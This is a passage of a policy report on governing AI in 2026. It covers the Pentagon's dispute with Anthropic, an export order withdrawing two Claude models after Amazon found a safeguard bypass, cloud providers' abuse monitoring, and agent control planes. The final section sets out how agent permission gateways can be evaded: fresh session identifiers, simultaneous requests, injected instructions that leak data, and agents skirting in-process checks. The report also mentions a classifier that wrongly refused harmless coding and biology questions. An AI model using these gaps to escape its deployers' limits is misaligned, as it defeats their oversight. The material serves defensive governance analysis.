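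The government's remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was a lack of trust. According to Lawfare's account of the government's case, officials feared that the company would build undisclosed guardrails into its models to impose its own morality. The main incident they cited was an Anthropic executive asking a contractor about a sensitive operation. Media reports in the court record, summarised by Bot Mutiny, said the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software firm, about Claude's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

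The majority's point about future versions supports testing every new model and keeping a second supplier ready. It is a weak reason to treat Anthropic as more dangerous than its rivals, because a company planning secret sabotage would have had little to gain from arguing openly for months about two restrictions.

### Who decides what is lawful and acceptable

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On this view, Congress and the president set the limits on war and surveillance, and a company's unelected executives should not add their own. There is also the practical concern that a commander facing an incoming attack cannot wait for a software company's permission. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a ban.

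Anthropic denied wanting a say in military operations. In a statement on 26 February, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". The company had set its two limits in advance, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it found them unacceptable.

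Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but they disagreed about whether Anthropic could sell it a general-purpose model with two uses excluded. The Pentagon has good reason to listen to Anthropic on autonomous weapons, because Anthropic knows how Claude fails, although the Pentagon can run its own tests. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance is more political, since it depends on how far one thinks the government should watch its citizens. A private company has no authority to settle that question for the country, but it can still decline to help.

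Under an "any lawful use" term, the government's own lawyers initially decide which uses are allowed, because they are the first to interpret the law. The term also permits uses that the law fails to address. If no statute forbids combining millions of Americans' commercially available records into individual profiles, for example, a contract with this term allows it.

### Rival suppliers and the appeals

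Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the military. Amodei wrote to his staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater". It is unclear whether that layer could block anything the Pentagon considers lawful. On 3 March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they might approve of one military strike and disapprove of another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to a transcript quoted by Techdirt, a technology blog. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

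OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon shows the limit of a developer's power over a large customer. Anthropic could refuse to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms, but it could not stop the Pentagon from getting a capable model elsewhere. Its refusal kept Claude out of the two prohibited uses but did not necessarily prevent them. Kraakman's reliability condition fails here much as it does when a banned hacker switches to another model, except that the Pentagon can also punish the company that refused it.

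Replacing a supplier still takes time, and some models are harder to replace than others. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude and required Anthropic to keep supplying the model in the meantime. In April, while the government was defending its designations in court, news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding software flaws. White House officials discussed further collaboration with Amodei that month. In June, however, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Techdirt reported.

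After the two rulings, defence contractors may do business with Anthropic, but the designation under the 2018 law remains in force. According to MeriTalk, a government-technology news site, the designation bars contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

Neither dispute is over. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case, arguing that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary updated in mid-November, lists the case as ongoing and records no settlement. As of 20 November,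 the D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to grant the rehearing. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

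## The US government forces Anthropic to withdraw two models

The Pentagon could ban Claude from its own systems and contracts, but everyone else could keep using it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use the company's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within five hours, Anthropic had switched off both models for every customer worldwide, including Americans.

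### The launch and Amazon's warning

Some officials were already uneasy about who could use Anthropic's strongest models. In April the company had started Project Glasswing, which gave 12 partners an earlier model, Mythos Preview, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article, reports that the government approved a list of 111 organisations for an expansion of the programme and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. According to a Washington Post report cited in the article, one of the additions was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

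On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source close to Anthropic, that the company had told the government about the release several times and that nobody objected.

Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the company promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Herrera and Nolan attribute this account to two people familiar with Amazon. Jassy also told Bessent that he worried about the hacking abilities of other labs' models. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning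 from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable, which would make it less likely that the subject came up by chance.

Anthropic has confirmed that Amazon's report led to the order. The evidence for Jassy's call is also strong, but the call was probably not the only cause. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised the matter.

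Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. It also sold Fable 5 through Bedrock and what AWS (2026) calls Claude Platform on AWS, but it trains models that compete with Claude. A shutdown would hurt Amazon as an investor and a seller of Fable, might help it as a rival, and would spare it the embarrassment of hosting a model that someone had used in an attack. Because these interests conflict, the outcome is weak evidence of Jassy's motives. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide Just 72 Hours After Becoming* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not publicly accused Amazon of bad faith, and Amazon's decision to warn Anthropic first counts against bad faith.

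If Amazon had merely stopped selling Fable on Bedrock, customers could still have got it from Anthropic, Google or Microsoft. By going to the government, Amazon helped bring about the model's withdrawal from all of them. Its power to do this came from Jassy's access to senior officials, not from any contract. A small security firm with the same finding would probably have lacked that access.

### The ultimatum of 12 June

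The two sides give different accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that officials asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls when he refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to comply and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Both accounts could be true, since Amodei may well have refused a demand that he had little time to examine.

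They also disagree about how serious the weakness was. Sacks compared its effect to operating a cyber weapon. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could reproduce what Amazon had obtained. That is good evidence that Amazon's results were not dangerous in themselves, but it does not fully answer officials' concern that Fable is built on a more capable model than its competitors and that a more skilful user might extract more from it. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, later judged even Fable's original safeguards to be extraordinarily strong. If so, the emergency was smaller than the government's response implied.

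### Why an order about foreign nationals cut off everyone

The letter effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw the two models, although it did not order a shutdown. This was because of the people the letter covered and how little Anthropic knew about its users.

Export law mainly covers goods, software and technical information that leave the country. Under its "deemed export" rule, however, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. Blocking connections from abroad would therefore not have been enough. A German engineer working in Chicago without permanent residence also counted as a foreign national, as did some of Anthropic's own researchers.

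Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. A network address may indicate a user's location, but not their citizenship. The order took effect immediately, and violations could bring civil and criminal penalties. Business accounts made the problem harder, because one account may serve thousands of people whom Anthropic never sees. Greenberg Traurig's client advisory *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that a foreign employee might use the model indirectly, through an internal tool or an autonomous agent that passes on requests. With more time, Anthropic might have kept serving customers who could vouch for all their users.

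It is doubtful that the law allowed such a broad order. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence. Such letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation the letter cited covers military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as China and Russia. But the letter applied to all foreign nationals and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

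A deemed export also requires a "release" of technology. Fable's users send it text and get text back, while the weights stay on the servers. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could still argue that a rival can train a copy of a model on enough of the model's answers, as Anthropic has accused the Chinese lab DeepSeek of doing. The Harvard essay counters that the deemed-export rule exempts ordinary compiled software, even though people can reverse-engineer that too.

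In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the government, suggesting that a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they helped someone build hacking tools. But he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, which restricts the models and doesn't mention any particular kind of answer. He also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

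### Agents that lost their model

The order went to Anthropic, which then asked AWS to revoke both models "for all users in all regions", according to an AWS notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that Microsoft's cloud and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot also lost access to Fable. Running sessions began to fail, and new requests quietly fell back to a substitute model.

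Silently replacing a withdrawn model can be riskier than an outage, because the agent keeps its company card and database permissions while a different model controls how it uses them. A business that tested its purchasing agent with Fable wouldn't know whether the agent would handle a confusing invoice as well with an older model. Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models remained available, but Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to check whether their policies and promises to customers allowed the switch. It also told them to find every tool that might call the withdrawn models and to keep a record of any replacement.

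The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK were using Fable when it was withdrawn. The model had been on sale for only three days, so few deployers had probably come to depend on it, but the same order a year later could have stopped far more work. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) reports a lobbyist's view that companies must now plan for the government removing part of their technology. In June, a deployer would have needed a second model that it had already tested, because buying the same model through two clouds would have been no protection.

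### The terms of the models' return

Access returned in two stages. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government knew who would be using it. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to supply it to a list of trusted organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The letter granting permission, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic.

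Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Anthropic promised to restore it on other companies' clouds as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that it was working on Bedrock on 1 July.

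Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging more often than before. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports complaints that Fable had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government, some of which extended earlier cooperation:

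- It will give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- It will tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and show them its threat reports before publication.
- It will set aside staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary testing standard for all leading developers.

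Separately, Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to rate how serious a bypass is. The draft considers how much more the bypass lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it requires and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. Such a scale could have given both sides more definite criteria to argue over on 12 June. Drafting it jointly would also let Amazon help write the standard for judging models that compete with its own.

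### Voluntary testing or a licence

President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models ten days before Commerce sent its letter. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises a mandatory licence or other form of advance permission.

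The administration completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, developers would restrict their own employees' access and log everyone who uses the model. An official defended the secrecy to The Next Web, saying that the government need not broadcast a document just because it is unclassified. There is good reason to hide tests of hacking ability, because publishing them could help attackers and let developers train models to pass. That reasoning hardly applies to the rules on who reviews a model and how long they may take.

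Critics on the left and right call the result licensing in practice. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, predicted this when the president signed the order. He repeated the charge in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) after officials intervened with a second company, OpenAI. In late June the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to begin with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released the model broadly in July, after the administration approved it.

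*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the export order turned every later government request into an implied threat. It warns that secret rules would let a president hold back one developer's model while approving a competitor's, or give political allies early access.

The White House denies that it grants approvals. An official quoted by Quartz (2026) said that all cooperation was voluntary and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". That matches the executive order, and OpenAI may have had the legal right to refuse. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the process in the order. According to Nolan, another official told Axios that any future model more capable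 than Mythos would have to go through the government before release.

The critics are right about developers with models that powerful. Such a developer can skip the review only by risking an order like the one in June, which took a product off the market within hours. Yet the system lacks the published criteria and right of appeal that normally protect licence applicants. Anthropic objects to that lack of process more than to the power itself. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent law. The framework was still unpublished by mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models it covers as one of the unanswered questions.

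The framework excludes open-weight models, according to Axios. A developer that publishes its weights can therefore avoid the review, even though no later order could recall the copies.

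## Microsoft cuts off a military customer, and what cloud providers can see

A cloud provider can cut off a customer without waiting for a government order. On 25 September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Journalists had reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft acted without opening any of the unit's files.

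### Seven weeks from a news report to a cut-off

The Guardian published the report, produced with +972 Magazine and Local Call, on 6 August 2025. According to Human Rights Watch's (2025) summary, the military intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store and process vast numbers of calls intercepted each day in Gaza and the West Bank.

Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an outside consultancy. The company said its standard terms already prohibited using Azure to store calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians, so the reviewers had to find out whether the customer had done this.

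In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company does not read customers' content "in this type of investigation". The reviewers relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These showed that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands, along with AI services. Smith said this supported "elements of" the Guardian's report, and he thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments.

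Those records alone could not have shown whether the customer was conducting surveillance. A large amount of rented storage in the Netherlands could just as easily hold satellite images or old payroll files as phone calls. The Guardian's witnesses gave Microsoft a reason to interpret its records as evidence of surveillance.

Microsoft disabled only particular subscriptions and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The cut-off may not have ended the surveillance. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's request for comment. The digital-rights group EFF welcomed Microsoft's decision and complained that Amazon had not acknowledged EFF's request for information.

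Microsoft had announced its review publicly, and the unit had seven weeks between the first report and the cut-off to copy its files. Anthropic bans hackers without notice partly to avoid this. But Microsoft had a contract with a government ministry and had not yet checked the allegations, and a sudden cut-off could have disrupted lawful work.

### What a cloud can stop and what it can see

Suppose a business runs a customer-service agent on Azure and rents the model from another company. If the model's developer bans the business, the business can connect the agent to a different model. If Microsoft disables the Azure subscription, the agent's code stops running and the business loses access to its logs and customer database. Microsoft can also refuse to sell it anything more. Cloud providers also have influence through the control planes they sell, which businesses use to set their agents'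 permissions.

To bill its customers, a cloud provider must track how much data each one stores and in which country, how many machines it runs, and which services it calls. The provider usually does not know what the data is about. For the testing laboratory's purchasing agent, it would see a small database and a steady stream of calls to a model, but not that the agent was buying gloves.

Cloud providers' access to customer data is limited partly by their own promises. Smith presented Microsoft's refusal to read the ministry's files as a commitment to privacy, and a company can change its commitments. Encryption is a firmer limit, because a provider cannot read files encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. But software usually has to decrypt data to work on it, so cloud companies also build systems that keep their own staff from accessing running machines. AWS describes Bedrock's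 version of this as "zero operator access".

Hospitals and banks would have little reason to trust a cloud provider whose staff opened customers' files whenever a newspaper made an accusation. But a promise not to open those files also protects customers who break the rules, and few of them will be investigated for months by journalists with sources inside the organisation. The promise also covers anyone who rents ordinary servers to run an open-weight model. The provider can see that the processors are busy and the bill is paid, but not what the model is doing, which is one reason for proposals to make providers check the identity of people who buy large amounts of computing.

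A cloud provider can learn much more when it sells access to a hosted model. The customer's prompts then pass through a service that the provider or the model's developer runs, and automated filters can scan them.

### Who monitors Claude on other companies' clouds

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude, and Anthropic's usage policy applies on all three clouds. Monitoring differs because the companies divide the work of running the model differently on each cloud. The table shows the arrangements for Claude Fable as of November 2026. It leaves out a separate version of Claude that Google sells and Anthropic runs.

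| | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | AWS | Google | Anthropic |
| Whose rules apply | Anthropic's and AWS's | Anthropic's and Google's | Anthropic's, plus Microsoft's marketplace terms |
| Who looks for abuse | AWS | Google and Anthropic | Anthropic |
| How long prompts are kept by default | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | 30 days |
| Whether Anthropic can see prompts | No | Yes, for Fable 5 | Yes |
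| Who can stop the service directly | AWS | Google | Anthropic or Microsoft |

AWS says Anthropic requires human review of Fable traffic on Bedrock, which AWS carries out and now applies to Fable 5.2 as well. AWS uses the label "legacy" for the setting that sent prompts to Anthropic in June. Use of Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, leaves no record. For most of OpenAI's models, AWS keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag.

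Anthropic therefore depends on AWS to enforce its rules on Bedrock, but it has a say in exemptions, because AWS and the developer decide together which customers may use such a model without retention.

Google gives Anthropic a larger role even when Google runs the model. Google Cloud logs every prompt and answer for models it classes as "Advanced AI", which include all versions of Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra. Customers who want Fable 5 must also agree to share their logs with Anthropic. In August Google Cloud named only itself as searching these logs with automated tools, but by November it said the developers searched them too. Google's staff can assess flagged prompts, ask the customer to explain them, and suspend the customer from its AI platform or from all of Google Cloud. Anthropic's commercial terms apply, so it could presumably end its own agreement with a customer, but Google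 would have to switch off the service.

Google monitors many large customers less closely when they use its own models. For most versions of Gemini, Google by default does not log prompts for abuse monitoring if the customer has a negotiated master agreement. For a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on hacking requests, Google keeps logs inside the customer's own environment, but its terms do not let Google staff read the logs of customers with master agreements. A bank that doesn't want its prompts monitored therefore has a reason to choose Gemini over Claude on Google's cloud. Google profits from that difference, but Anthropic caused part of it by insisting that data be retained and shared.

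Anthropic runs Claude itself on Foundry, Microsoft's service for building AI applications. Microsoft calls Anthropic the "data processor", the company that handles the customer's data, even when the model runs on Azure's machines. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, flagged prompts from those machines stay in Azure's storage, where Anthropic can review them, while the filters' scores go to Anthropic's own systems. On Foundry, Fable and Mythos run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Microsoft says in documentation from April 2026 that it gives the model's developer each customer's contact details and usage volume. Anthropic can therefore connect suspicious prompts to a named business and stop serving it without asking Microsoft.

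Microsoft treats OpenAI's models differently. It runs them itself and checks prompts against its own code of conduct, though some large customers can apply to change that monitoring. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that some European businesses find OpenAI's models on Azure easier to approve for this reason. An engineer working with a large Dutch bank said the bank barred Claude on Foundry because of where the data might go.

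These arrangements affect who can detect an attack that a user spreads over several accounts. Anthropic has the best chance of connecting accounts on its own service and on Foundry, because it can compare them. If the attacker moves part of the work to Bedrock, neither AWS nor Anthropic sees the whole attack unless they exchange leads.

### Customers who refuse to be logged

Anthropic wanted 30 days of records because the most serious misuse may not be visible in any single exchange. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that a filter that checks each request and then deletes it can miss an operation spread over many sessions and accounts, or a thief using a customer's stolen access key.

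Many customers would not accept the rule. Banks and law firms hold information that only certain people may legally see, and letting another company store it means changing contracts and notifying clients. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* reports that Microsoft, which sells Claude, restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 because of the retention requirement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists this problem among several reasons Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026.

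Anthropic reached a compromise with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Each customer keeps the logs in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of those logs for signs of hacking, biological weapons work or stolen credentials. Alerts go to the customer's security staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read the logs. The temporary exemption from retention covers the period before this system is available, and on Bedrock it ends on 31 December 2026.

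This should work well when a bank's access key has been stolen, because the bank will want to know. It should also help against a rogue employee. It would do little when the customer's own management is responsible for the misuse. If an intelligence agency used such a system to analyse intercepted calls, for example, the alert would go to the agency itself. The safety of the compromise therefore depends on which customers Anthropic allows to use it.

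### Who depends on whom

Anthropic needs cloud providers both to run its models and to sell them. It filed the prospectus for its first public share offering on 26 October 2026. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that 47 percent of Anthropic's sales in 2025 went through Amazon and Google. In the first nine months of 2026, cloud providers accounted for 48 percent.

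Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, including about $390 billion from Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion. It must pay much of the $475 billion however little computing it needs, while many of its own customers can leave with little or no notice.

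These figures are strong evidence that cloud providers have the final say. If Amazon or Google stopped supplying Anthropic, Anthropic would lose computing power and a large share of its sales at the same time. A cloud provider could also harm Anthropic in less visible ways. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that these suppliers compete with Anthropic and could "prioritize their own compute needs". They may also learn enough about Anthropic's business to help them plan their own.

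But a cloud provider that cut off Anthropic would lose one of its biggest customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also invested in the company, and Fortune (2026) expected Amazon and Google to be among those gaining the most from its share offering. Their investments may not give them much formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, held mainly by "strategic business partners".

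Cloud providers also need models that their customers want, and that gave Anthropic bargaining power in June, when AWS made its exception to Bedrock's privacy guarantee. AWS told customers at launch that Anthropic required the data. Many regulated businesses had chosen Bedrock for the guarantee, and security analysts at Securosis wrote that without it, Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service "with fewer features".

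Anthropic's advantage did not last, because the customers had more leverage than either company. AWS and Anthropic both lose revenue when a bank refuses to use Fable, and by autumn 2026 both had made concessions. A developer whose model was in less demand would probably have had to accept AWS's privacy terms from the start.

A cloud provider can overrule an ordinary customer by suspending its whole account. It has to bargain with a leading developer, because cutting one off completely would be too expensive to be much use as a threat in a dispute about logs or usage rules. Cloud providers could gain bargaining power if several developers offered equally good models, since they could then do without one of them.

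Anthropic is trying to reduce its dependence on cloud providers. It has built software that moves work among different clouds and types of chip, and it has begun leasing its own data centres under a programme called Anthropic Direct, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. Outside partners will still secure the buildings and power and manage the sites. The programme also does not reduce Anthropic's reliance on cloud providers to sell Claude, because a business that buys Claude through Amazon or Google can pick a competitor's model from the same catalogue.

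## Companies set their own agents' permissions

A business that rents its model from one company and its computing from another can still limit what its agent does, because the business supplies the accounts, passwords and tools the agent needs. Amazon, Microsoft and other companies sell software, called control planes, that enforces these limits automatically. Microsoft (2026) reports that customers had registered more than 50 million agents with its control plane, Agent 365, by mid-November 2026.

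### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle complaints. The agent may refund up to $500 on its own, and a manager must approve anything larger. A customer reports that a coffee machine arrived broken and asks for $450 back.

The control plane first establishes who is making the request. Microsoft gives each agent in Agent 365 an identity in Entra, the directory that many companies also use for employees' accounts. Amazon's control plane, AgentCore, checks the identity of whoever calls its gateway, the software between an agent and its tools. Rules can then depend on that identity, as in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, where the sample refund rule applies only to a user named John.

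The agent also needs credentials, which prove its identity and determine what it can open. Microsoft (2026) distinguishes agents that borrow an employee's access from agents that have their own. Borrowed access is easy to set up but often too broad. An agent that sorts a finance director's inbox may be able to open everything the director can. The shop can give its complaints agent a separate account that is limited to looking up orders and paying refunds.

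The model now returns the name of the refund tool and the details to fill in, and the shop's software sends them to the gateway. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* gives the example of a $450 refund for order 12345, with "Defective product" as the reason. The gateway checks the request against the shop's rules and lets it through only if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does. If the shop has written no rule about refunds, the agent gets an error message beginning "Tool Execution Denied".

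The gateway runs outside the agent's own code, so tricking the model doesn't change the gateway's rules. If a customer gets the model to request a $5,000 refund, the gateway will still refuse it. An instruction in the agent's prompt is much weaker. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that telling an agent not to do something makes the action less likely but does not prevent it.

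A $700 refund needs a manager's approval, and an AgentCore rule can check that the approval came first. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if an approval tool has returned a yes within the past hour for the same stock and number of shares. The gateway receives only the tool's answer, so the shop must make sure that the tool really sends the request to a manager.

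OpenAI's Agents SDK, a free toolkit for building agents, puts the approval step in the company's own software, so the company depends less on a cloud provider. A programmer marks a tool as needing approval, and the agent pauses until someone accepts or rejects the call. But Kaptein and colleagues warn that an agent that can write and run code may be able to bypass checks inside its own process. They also doubt that people can review requests properly when many agents send them all day. A manager who gets 300 refund requests in an afternoon will probably start approving them without reading them.

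AgentCore logs each decision, so the shop's security staff can later see what the agent requested and whether the gateway allowed it. They can't tell from the log whether the coffee machine was really broken. The shop can also test a new rule in log-only mode, which records what the rule would have blocked without blocking anything.

The shop also needs a way to stop its agent. In Agent 365, an administrator can block an agent for the whole organisation, but the effect depends on which tool was used to build it. According to Microsoft, blocking an agent made in Copilot Studio removes it from Copilot and from products such as Outlook and Teams, while blocking one made in Microsoft Foundry removes it only from Copilot Chat. If the shop's agent was made in Foundry and answered customers on the shop's website, the administrator would have to stop it outside Agent 365. In AgentCore, the shop could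 block all refunds by adding a "forbid" rule, which overrides every "permit" rule.

### What the $500 limit misses

AWS describes its sample rule as allowing refunds of "$500 or less", but the code allows only amounts below $500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

A bigger problem is that the rule applies to each refund separately. AgentCore's basic rules are written in Cedar, which keeps no record of earlier requests. In 2026 AWS added Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can depend on what the agent has already done. The table shows the effect of adding a Dogwood rule that blocks a refund if it would bring the total for one session to $1,000 or more. A session is a group of requests that the shop's software has labelled with the same identifier.

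| What the agent tries to do | Limit on each refund | With a session total as well |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $700 without approval | Blocked | Blocked |
| Refund $450 three times in one session | All three allowed | Third refund blocked |
| Refund $450 in each of three sessions | All three allowed | All three allowed |
| Refund $450 for a machine that works | Allowed | Allowed |
| Look up a customer's address, then email it to a stranger | Not covered | Not covered |

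The third row matters because AWS recommends starting a new session for each conversation, so a dishonest customer could get three allowances by opening three chats. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that a limit on the number of calls in a session is "not a security control against a determined caller", since the caller supplies the session identifier. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* suggests keeping one identifier per user when a company wants a daily limit. The three chats would then share one allowance, but a customer with three accounts would still get three.

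A cap on total spending can also fail when requests arrive together. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent that sends three $2,000 transfers at once under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet. Changing one word makes the rule add up requested transfers instead, so it blocks the third.

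The last row of the table shows the problem that most concerns Kaptein and colleagues. Looking up an address and sending an email are both ordinary parts of the agent's job, but together they can leak private data. An attacker may cause such a leak by hiding instructions in a complaint. A Dogwood rule can stop some of these combinations. In one of AWS's examples, a hospital's agent cannot send anything to outside systems for the rest of a session once it has opened a patient's record. This prevents a leak but would also block an appointment reminder.

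Two agents can together break a rule that neither breaks alone. Kaptein and colleagues imagine a bank that must keep information about its advisers' confidential deals from its traders. An advisory agent that knows about a pending deal gives a task to a trading agent, and information passes between them. The bank has to see both agents' actions to notice the violation. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with the company Kyvvu, and their paper reports no experiments, but the examples don't depend on any particular product.

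The gateway also checks only some of what an agent does. AgentCore's rules apply to tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to other software, but the gateway always lets an agent read documents that a server offers as MCP "resources". An agent that has the database password in its own code can connect to the database without going through the gateway.

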